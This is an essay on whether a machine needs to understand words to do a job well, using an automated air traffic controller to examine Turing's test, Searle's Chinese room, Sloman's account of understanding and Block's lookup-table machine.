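# Whether a Machine Must Understand the Words It Uses to Do Its Job Well

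## What the question asks

Whether a machine can understand language is an old question in the philosophy of mind. It became a practical one when large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, began to hold conversations and pass professional exams. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that "understanding" has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. Air traffic control is a useful test case because controllers do much of their work in a small, strictly regulated vocabulary, and anyone with a radar screen can see whether their words had the intended effect.

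A controller says, "Speedbird 123, climb flight level two one zero." Speedbird is the radio name of British Airways, and flight level 210 is roughly 21,000 feet on an altimeter set to a standard air pressure. The crew repeats the instruction and climbs. If a machine in the controller's place issued the same words at the same moment, the aircraft would still climb and stay well clear of everything else. Someone might object that the machine does not know what "climb" means. Two answers about what would then be missing have serious defenders. One is that nothing a passenger has any reason to care about would be missing. The other is that the machine's words would lack whatever makes them an instruction about an aircraft, rather than noises that happen to send aircraft upwards.

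### What controllers do with words

Air traffic controllers divide the sky into blocks of airspace called sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. The London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated copy of that airspace. Staff merge sectors when traffic allows, so 5 to 15 merged sectors are usually open. A tactical controller runs each one, often with support from a planning controller. Controllers of neighbouring sectors agree where and at what level an aircraft will cross the boundary, and the controller handing it over tells the crew to change radio frequency.

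The controller's main duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum used in the UK course for new en route controllers, who handle traffic between airports: 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet in height. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. The course also requires a fail-safe method, in which trainees try to arrange the traffic so that separation would hold even if they gave no further instructions. For example, if Speedbird 123 needs to climb through another aircraft's level, the controller limits the climb to 1,000 feet below that level, or first turns the other aircraft to pass behind, rather than counting on stopping the climb in time.

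An instruction or permission of this kind is called a clearance. The simulator that Pepper and colleagues built offers eleven types, which cover headings, routes, speeds, levels and changes of frequency. The type for an immediate climb or descent takes one input, a flight level, and its only effect is to send the aircraft there at once. The pilot repeats a clearance back to the controller, who checks this "readback" for errors.

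The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, describes an accident that shows why that check matters. A pilot took a descent clearance to mean a descent "to" 400 feet. The readback was non-standard, the controller did not notice the mistake in it, and the aircraft hit a hillside at 437 feet above sea level, killing everyone on board. UK controllers therefore put "flight level", "altitude" or "height" in front of the number. They also leave out "to" before a flight level, as in "climb flight level two one zero". The Civil Aviation Authority's *Radiotelephony Manual* (2011) explains that a listener could confuse "to" with the figure two.

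A program with no knowledge of hills would have caught the error in this accident by comparing the digits in the clearance with the digits in the readback, provided that it recognized them correctly. Still, the accident seems to be a reason to want a controller that knows what height is, because wrong words about height killed people.

### The functional notion and the semantic notion

On the functional notion, understanding words means being able to use them and respond to them correctly in the situations that matter. A controller understands "climb" if they say it to the right aircraft at the right time, notice when the crew reads back "two zero zero", respond sensibly when the crew answers that it cannot climb, and say "descend" when the traffic requires it. On this view, there is no further fact about whether they know what the word means. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large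 language models*, uses the phrase "functional understanding" in much this way, for the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin holds that current language models show a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

The notion has two well-known roots in twentieth-century philosophy. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is an ability in its own right, not a matter of first consulting a set of facts. Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use in the language, and later writers extended this idea to understanding. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives the example of a person who understands "bottle" when they can use the word appropriately in different contexts.

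The answer depends heavily on which situations count as "the situations that matter", so someone has to specify them. One correct clearance is weak evidence that a controller does the job well, and a thousand issued in light traffic may not be much stronger. The list would have to include garbled transmissions and crews who do not follow instructions.

The semantic notion instead defines understanding words as grasping what they mean or refer to. Correct use may show this grasp but does not constitute it. Defenders of this notion rely on the difference between syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics, which is what the symbols stand for. In the 1940s Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out the steps by hand. The operator works only with syntax and, as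 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, might write down "N–QB7" without knowing that it moves a knight, or even that the moves belong to a game. John Searle later built his Chinese room argument on the same arrangement.

The operator's marks lack intentionality for the operator. In this technical sense, intentionality has little to do with intending and means being about something. A thought can be about Manhattan, or about Harry Potter, who never existed. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls across sand and leaves a track that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill. The shape is right, but nothing the ant did connects it with him. Someone who holds the semantic notion suspects the same of the machine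 that says "climb".

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. It can run through perception, action or a community of speakers. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number itself has no link to a fruit, but the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries, and on one view this history makes the output about strawberries too. It is disputed whether a language model inherits a connection from human writers in the same way, and some critics say grounding requires senses or an intention to communicate. Cheryl Chen, a Harvard philosopher, told the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. This objection applies less clearly to a machine that controls air traffic, because it would read radar returns and direct aircraft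 with its words. Such a machine has a better claim to grounding than a program trained only on text about flying.

### Judging from outside and judging from inside

The two notions define understanding. There are also two separate criteria for judging whether a machine has it. A behavioural criterion is based only on inputs and outputs, in this case what the radar showed and what the machine said. An internal-state criterion is based on how the machine produces its outputs, for example whether it represents the heights of the aircraft anywhere.

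The functional notion does not have to go with the behavioural criterion, or the semantic notion with the internal-state one, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One holds a list of measured distances and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. It ignores air resistance and scores 76 per cent. If understanding consists in the test score, the program with the list understands falling better. If the score is only evidence of understanding, one may prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. But the formula also gives an answer for times that are not on the list, and the list does not. A person who cares only about what a system can do therefore has a reason to prefer the formula too, as long as they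 care about more than one test.

That person also has a reason to look inside the machine. No test covers every situation that matters, and a busy sector has too many combinations of aircraft, levels and speeds to try them all. Knowing how a machine gets its answers helps predict what it will do in untested cases. Functionalism, a theory of mind, gives a more theoretical reason. It defines a mental state by its causal role in a system, much as a doorstop is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. The role of a belief includes its effects on other beliefs, so two machines with identical outputs may still differ in ways that matter to a functionalist.

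*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers an account of this inward-looking sort. On this view, a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. The controlling machine would need an internal model of where the aircraft are and how fast they climb, a dependable link from radar returns to that model, and good forecasts from it. These conditions don't require the machine to mean anything by its words, so a defender of the functional notion can accept them all. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

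People who think that understanding is a grasp of meaning also rely on behaviour all the time, since they have little else to go on with one another. Bar examiners, for example, take a high score as evidence of legal understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable because the score usually comes with relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored in the top tenth on that exam with no experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam measures in people. Its score was therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a person. The same doubt would apply to a machine that passed an exam for trainee controllers.

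This doubt does not depend on the semantic notion, and it is the one that should worry anyone deciding whether to use such a machine. Chen and colleagues allow that performance might be what matters most when an AI system is simply a tool. Stratos Idreos, a Harvard computer scientist, goes further in the Gazette, where he looks forward to specialised models that find cures for rare diseases even if they "don't know what disease is". One can agree with him and still want to know whether the performance will hold up in difficult conditions.

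### Turing's replacement for the question

The best-known behavioural criterion comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon dropped it, because settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying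 the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing was writing about thinking, and his game needs a further step to become an account of understanding. He came close to taking that step when he compared the game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his sample, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the poet's sonnet. The poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner replies that "a winter's day" would scan, and the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner tests understanding through these follow-up questions. A recording could produce the first line of the sonnet, just as it could say "climb flight level two one zero", but it couldn't answer if asked why not two three zero. The philosopher Ned Block later asked what would follow if someone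 stored replies to the follow-up questions as well.

Turing's imitation game is in one way too hard a test for choosing an air traffic controller, because a machine that could not discuss sonnets might still keep aircraft apart. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose the game because it thinks so differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well.

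### Two questions that get mixed in

Whether a machine understands its words is a different question from whether people understand the machine, though arguments about the first tend to slide into the second. Engineers often cannot say how a trained neural network reaches its outputs, a difficulty known as the black box problem. Turing wanted to admit machines to the imitation game even if their builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and he saw no reason this would keep them from playing well. Conversely, an engineer can completely understand a machine that issues clearances by following a small set of hand-written rules, but this leaves open whether the machine understands "climb".

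People also mix up the question of whether a machine understands with the question of whether it is conscious. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view means you can be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to other people. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before he could answer his own question about machines. It is at least possible to imagine understanding and consciousness occurring separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of a program that understands without being conscious, and of a robot with the consciousness of a dog and no grasp of language.

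Some philosophers tie understanding to conscious experience. Chen and colleagues report one argument that deeper understanding needs the conscious experience of imagining. For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The case for experience has some force for words such as "grief" or "love", but it is harder to see what a feeling would add to "climb". Nobody has an accepted way to measure experience in a machine, so an aviation authority could not make it a condition of approval.

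## Searle's Chinese room: right answers without understanding

In 1980 the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could answer questions as well as a native speaker without understanding any of them. He was responding to programs, very limited by later standards, that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but anyone who has been to a restaurant will answer that he didn't. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they will answer that he did. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they held a "script", a hand-built representation of what normally happens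 in restaurants, and used it to fill the gaps.

Searle distinguished two claims people made about such programs. Weak AI is the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer is a mind, that it literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI. Neither claim is about how well a computer does a job.

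Searle added in a note that Schank himself did not necessarily hold the strong view. Schank had written in 1978 that his program SAM "understands", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he used the word in a fairly technical sense, meaning that SAM could represent the events of a story as a linked chain of causes. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

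### The man in the room

Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says minds work. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script," "a story" and "questions," or that they call the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers."

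The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Searle supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The English questions matter because they let us compare two equally good sets of answers from the same man, who understands only the English set.

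Searle concluded that a computer running the program understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks. Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he said that he and the computer understood no Chinese at all, just as his car and his adding machine understood nothing. He thought that saying an automatic door "knows" when to open was only a metaphor, which comes naturally because we extend our own purposes to our tools.

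Searle argued only that running the right program could never be enough by itself for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He also allowed that an artificial nervous system could understand if it were sufficiently like ours, and that Martians made of different stuff might too.

### The argument as premises

Searle restated the argument in 1984. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version it has three premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

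1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs do not amount to minds, and are not enough to produce them.

The story of the room supports premise 3, because the man has all the syntax anyone could give him and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle thinks premise 1 follows from what a program is, and premise 2 is a plain fact about people.

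Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. A program printed on paper is purely formal, but a computer running that program is a physical device in which some voltages cause others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

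Searle gave an answer of sorts in the original paper. A program, he wrote, has no causal powers except the power to produce its own next stage when the machine runs. Any other powers belong to the particular hardware, and the same program could always run on something that lacks them. His critics think that the way causes are organised inside a running machine could give its states a meaning, whatever the machine is made of. Searle thinks the material matters, and this disagreement underlies most of the argument over the room.

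### The systems reply

Searle had tried the example on researchers at several universities, and he published his answers to their objections along with it. One objection was that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the boxes of symbols, and that the whole system, rather than the man, understands Chinese.

Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know that the story was about hamburgers. Searle also rejected the suggestion that a subsystem inside the man understands Chinese. He argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He also thought the objection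 would attribute understanding to far too many things. A stomach turns inputs into outputs and, at some level of description, runs a program, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

The argument's weak point is the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, attacked this step in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In a later one-sentence version, quoted in Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, McCarthy accused Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first is interpreting.

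The philosopher David Cole made the same point with sample questions, including two quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If someone asks the room these questions in Chinese, the replies will not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so we can't conclude from his ignorance of Chinese that no one there understands it. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who sided with Searle, found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's rule-following without affecting that person's consciousness.

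I think Cole's point shows that the man's report about himself cannot settle the matter, but not that there is a second mind in the room. Whether someone sees a second mind or only a man with a very good memory depends on whether they already believe that the right organisation produces understanding.

### The robot reply

Another group of critics accepted that the man in the room understands nothing, but blamed his isolation from the outside world. They argued that a computer in a robot with a camera and limbs would come to know what its words refer to. This reply is the most relevant to a machine that controls air traffic.

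Searle first noted that the reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match and still doesn't know what any of them mean.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped to develop the computational theory of mind, agreed in 1980 that running a program is not sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, not that every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Tim Crane, another philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that if Searle memorised the rules and went out to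 live among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That seems right about Searle, who could watch people eating hamburgers. The implication for a computer is less clear, because it would have to work out the meanings by running another program.

Language models that act through software have made the dispute less hypothetical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it, and so gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". According to the paper, this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and changes the model itself only if developers later train it on records of what it did. Searle's man in the robot also received more text. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the meanings of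 words.

### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program copies the sequence of nerve firings in a native Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. If the speaker understands the story, how could the program not understand it?

Searle imagines the man operating a huge network of water pipes instead of handling paperwork. Each connection stands for a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the rule book tells the man which valves to open. After he has opened the right ones, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He argues that copying the pattern of neuron firings leaves out what matters, the brain's power to produce states that are about something, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't get anyone wet.

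In the original room, Searle could consult his own mind and report that he found no Chinese in it. The man at the valves only works the machinery, so the claim that the system doesn't understand Chinese rests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on an intuition that waterworks do not understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought such intuitions worth little. They imagined someone waving a magnet in a room, seeing no light, and concluding that James Clerk Maxwell was wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Anyone's intuitions about a brain they could walk around in would be just as poor a guide.

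Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your brain cells, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, you would keep talking exactly as you do now but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Nobody else could tell when, and it isn't obvious that you could either. Searle can reply that which materials support understanding is an empirical question, like which chemicals support photosynthesis. But a chemist can measure the sugar a plant makes, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure meaning separately from the behaviour that goes with it.

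### What Sloman found in simple computers

Aaron Sloman, who worked on philosophy and computing at the University of Sussex, thought the ordinary concept of understanding was too loose to give either side the definite answer it wanted. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), he treats the concept as a cluster of abilities, some of which an animal or machine may have without the others. He lists conditions that a machine might meet in using symbols to refer to things, and considers whether the computers of his day met each one.

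Ordinary computers met a surprising number of Sloman's conditions for understanding, even without any AI program. A computer can use a symbol to refer to a location in its own memory, in that the symbol directs the computer's actions to that location. An instruction has a meaning for the machine because it regularly causes the machine to perform a particular action. Symbols stand for numbers when the machine counts and adds with them, which Sloman thought was close to a young child's grasp of number words. What a complex expression stands for depends on what its parts stand for. The machine can also make an action conditional on the result of a test. A filing cabinet does none of this, though it may hold the same information. Other conditions, such as noticing that two stored descriptions are inconsistent and finding out which to reject, required AI programs.

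A modest program could link "Speedbird 123" in a clearance to one aircraft's record, treat 210 as a number greater than 200, and act on a mismatch between the clearance and the readback. In Sloman's terms, it would have some of the features of understanding. Unlike Searle, Sloman holds that it would have them whether or not any person interpreted its symbols.

Referring to something outside the machine is harder. Sloman argues that it requires some causal link with the world, but that the link can be indirect. He compares two programs, one with cameras and mechanical arms and the other with only a text terminal. The second could still think about the same world, he suggests, as a blind and paralysed person can who talks and listens. (Whether text could be the only source of a machine's meanings is a dispute that came to a head later, with language models.)

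His list also includes more demanding requirements. People have desires and preferences of their own, so what they understand matters to them, and no computer of 1985 had anything comparable. A machine without motives might understand well enough to be what he calls an "utterly slavish servant", but he would not trust it to run a large company, command a battle force or look after children, because those tasks need creativity and drive. He does not discuss controllers. Their routine work seems closer to the servant's, since much of it consists of applying fixed rules to a radar picture, but emergencies may be different.

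Searle would say that these are still only causes and effects, and that the machine has nothing like what he has when he reads English. Sloman challenges anyone who makes this objection to say precisely what is missing. Searle admits that he cannot say exactly what understanding English consists of, except that a biological structure like his can produce it. This weakens his case but does not refute it, since people could tell the living from the dead long before anyone could explain the difference.

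### Language models and the link with consciousness

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, a newsletter essay written after ChatGPT's release, argues that large language models refute Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle's rule book connects shapes with other shapes and contains nothing about meaning. A language model, by contrast, gives each word a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The model builds this map during training and uses it to produce its answers. On a simpler map with only two axes, speed and deadliness, a tiger would score high on both, while a rattlesnake would score high on deadliness but low on speed.

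A critic may object that such a map connects words only with other words. Nonzero answers that models with image recognition can also name an apple held up to a camera. It proposes defining understanding as the use of information structures functionally comparable to those human understanding depends on. This version of the functional notion takes the machine's internal workings into account. It leaves aside whether a machine experiences understanding, on the ground that nobody can find out.

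I doubt that this refutes Searle. He said that you could give the man any formal program, and given enough centuries, the man could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. The camera brings back the robot reply, which Searle had already answered. But the essay does identify a real difference in how Schank's programs and current ones arrive at their answers. Anyone who accepts its definition can reasonably conclude that language models have part of what understanding requires.

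Searle's recent defenders have mostly made the kind of argument that Nonzero rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot whose symbols were properly connected to the world would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. The philosopher Terry Horgan wrote in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese room is that genuine intentionality requires internal states with a felt character. A language model that described hamburgers perfectly would not count against either view, since neither man claimed that it would get the description wrong.

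Searle himself shifted the argument toward consciousness. In the 1980 paper he argues about understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. By 2010 he was describing the argument as proof that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". In his later work he seems to hold that a state is about something in its own right only if it could become conscious. Chalmers concluded that consciousness had been the real issue.

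This protects the argument against better machines but creates a problem. The encyclopedia describes a person who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly answers "12", but has the conscious experience of hearing a question about 10 and 14. If conscious experience determines understanding, the person did not understand the question, even though nobody marking the answer would suspect it.

Tying understanding to experience makes the question important in a different way, because people might owe something to a machine that had experiences, for its own sake, as they do to an animal that can suffer. Philosophers call this having moral status. Sloman thought that even after engineers had described in detail how a machine resembled and differed from a human being, people would still ask whether it could really feel pain. He regarded this as ultimately an ethical question, which calls for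 a decision about how to treat such machines. An authority that had reason to think its controlling machine was conscious might have to ask whether it was acceptable to run it all day or switch it off. Evidence that the machine was conscious would not show whether it keeps aircraft five miles apart.

### A clerk in the control room

Suppose somebody builds Searle's room for a sector of London airspace. Slips of paper covered in marks come in through a slot. The clerk inside has never heard of aeroplanes, and doesn't know that the marks record radar positions and the words of flight crews. She follows a rule book, copies out other marks and passes them back. Outside, a loudspeaker turns them into speech, such as "Speedbird 123, climb flight level two one zero." If the crew reads back "two zero zero", more marks arrive, and she uses the book to find the marks that correct the error. As in Searle's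 story, every message is what a first-rate controller would send.

A passenger on Speedbird 123 would be as safe with a controller that worked like Searle's room as with one who understood the words. Searle has to assume that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he wants to show that perfect answers can come without understanding. Nobody can therefore use his argument to predict that a machine will fail. Someone who says that an automated controller "doesn't really understand" may be right in Searle's sense, but that is no reason to expect a collision.

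The instruction would still have meaning. Searle held that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. On this account "climb" is still about an aircraft, because whoever wrote the rule book meant it that way and the pilot takes it that way. The pilot knows what it means, which is what the passenger needs. Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which leaves everyone dry, doesn't help him here either, because a simulated clearance moves a real aircraft once a crew hears it and complies. Sloman had noticed this difference, remarking that a robot may obey commands and answer questions while a simulated tornado will not make you wet.

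The passenger does have reason to worry if we stop assuming that the clerk performs perfectly. One problem is speed. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close a gap of five nautical miles in 20 seconds, and a person working through a thick rule book by hand would need far longer than that. Dennett thought that a system as slow as the Chinese room could not count as intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slowness has no bearing on whether something thinks. Whichever of them is right, a clearance that comes too late is useless to a controller. Sloman added that a person carrying out millions of steps would get tired or bored and make mistakes.

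As with GPT-4 and the bar exam, a good record is weaker evidence of future success without the knowledge that usually comes with it. The clerk knows nothing about height, so we need another reason to expect the room to keep giving the right answers.

That reason would have to come from the rule book. A book that directs her to calculate where each aircraft will be in five minutes deserves more trust than a list of past answers, as the formula for falling objects did. But it may have odd gaps. Nonzero mentions a language model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, models fail this way on facts stored during training, but not on facts included in their input. This fault might therefore not affect a machine that receives the current traffic picture as input, but it could affect one that relies on remembered facts about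 airspace. A passenger has good reason to care which kind of machine is in use, but cannot learn this from the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, because that premise applies equally to good and bad rule books.

Sloman disagreed with Searle about most things but agreed that behaviour alone is not enough and that it matters how a machine produces it. His reason was practical. A programmer with extraordinary foresight might prepare a huge lookup table of answers that passed a series of tests, but it would be unwise to rely on the machine in a situation the programmer had not anticipated.

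## A table of stored answers: Block's imagined machine and the aircraft collision-avoidance system

Sloman's programmer had to guess which questions would come up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine with a stored answer to every question anyone could ask. It would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, which is not quite the same as understanding words, but a machine without thought or reason would presumably not understand what it typed.

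### Every conversation, stored in advance

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large, clever team with ample money and time that lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The team might write those replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would if someone asked her silly questions over a teletype.

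The machine does very little with this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types out its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. No question could expose the machine, because the team has already stored replies to all of them.

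Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent itself. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas the machine's programmers worked out every answer before the interrogator arrived.

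An air traffic control machine built on Block's plan would store a clearance for every possible sequence of radar pictures and radio calls. Block thought the method could extend this far because an intelligent being's senses might register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. The machine would transmit "Climb flight level two one zero" at the right moment because someone had already considered exactly that traffic and decided that Speedbird 123 should climb. Block specified that his machine holds only finished answers, while Searle left the contents of his rule book open.

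### What the machine disproves

Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He first strengthened the definition in two ways. Turing's version relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply without relying on a judge. He also based the definition on what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, so that it would cover people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. His machine satisfies even this improved definition. If the machine is not intelligent, the definition is wrong, and intelligence depends partly on how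 a system produces its answers.

The example therefore counts against the behavioural criterion as an account of what intelligence is. It does much less damage to the criterion as a way of gathering evidence. Block accepts that we normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, and says only that performance can mislead us. He describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with the white pieces against one and the black against the other, and simply passes each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are brilliant and tell us nothing about his chess. (A colleague told Block that the story was true.)

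Block's conclusion is also weaker than Searle's. He accepted that a machine could be intelligent if its builders gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, and he thought the intelligence would then be the machine's own. He did not require it to work as people do, since he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals were intelligent just because they processed information quite differently. He required only a certain "richness" in the processing. He admitted that he could not say what this richness consisted of, but thought he did not need to, because we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a theory of life.

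Someone who holds the functional notion of understanding can either accept that the table understands English for an hour, since it uses the words correctly in every situation that could arise, or require that correct use come about in the right sort of way. If they choose the second option, they no longer judge by inputs and outputs alone. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, tries to avoid this choice by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

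If the team finished its work last year, the machine cannot discuss this morning's events. Block replied to this objection that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would know nothing of the last twenty-five years either. His reply seems fair for a conversation, but a controller's work depends almost entirely on current information about where the aircraft are. A table for controlling traffic would need an entry for everything the radar might show, which makes its size harder to ignore.

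### The size of the table

If each character can be any of 30 symbols (the 26 letters, a space and a few punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all the messages are gibberish, but if only one in a billion billion billion made sense, more than 10¹²⁰ would be left. The table also has to cover whole conversations. Block used an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them mean something, and that an hour's test would take about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

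Nobody could store such a table, so a real machine that kept up an unrestricted conversation for an hour would have to work out its replies in some other way. This is the practical case for Turing's test. Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004) defends the test by arguing that it is far harder to pass than its critics suppose. A few questions on any subject the interrogator likes can reveal a great deal, because nobody can prepare separately for every possible question. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, told readers of an AI mailing list that Dennett thought people had misunderstood and misused the test.

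Dennett illustrated one misuse with a test for great cities. If, on a day chosen at random, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and eat an elaborate French fish dish for lunch, you are probably in a great city. But a small town could pass by hiring some musicians and a cook and renting a cheap Rembrandt, so the test works only if nobody has arranged for the town to pass it. Dennett warned that people would similarly overrate the computer systems they came to rely on. They would see a few good answers and assume the rest of the competence was there too, as it would be in a person who gave those answers.

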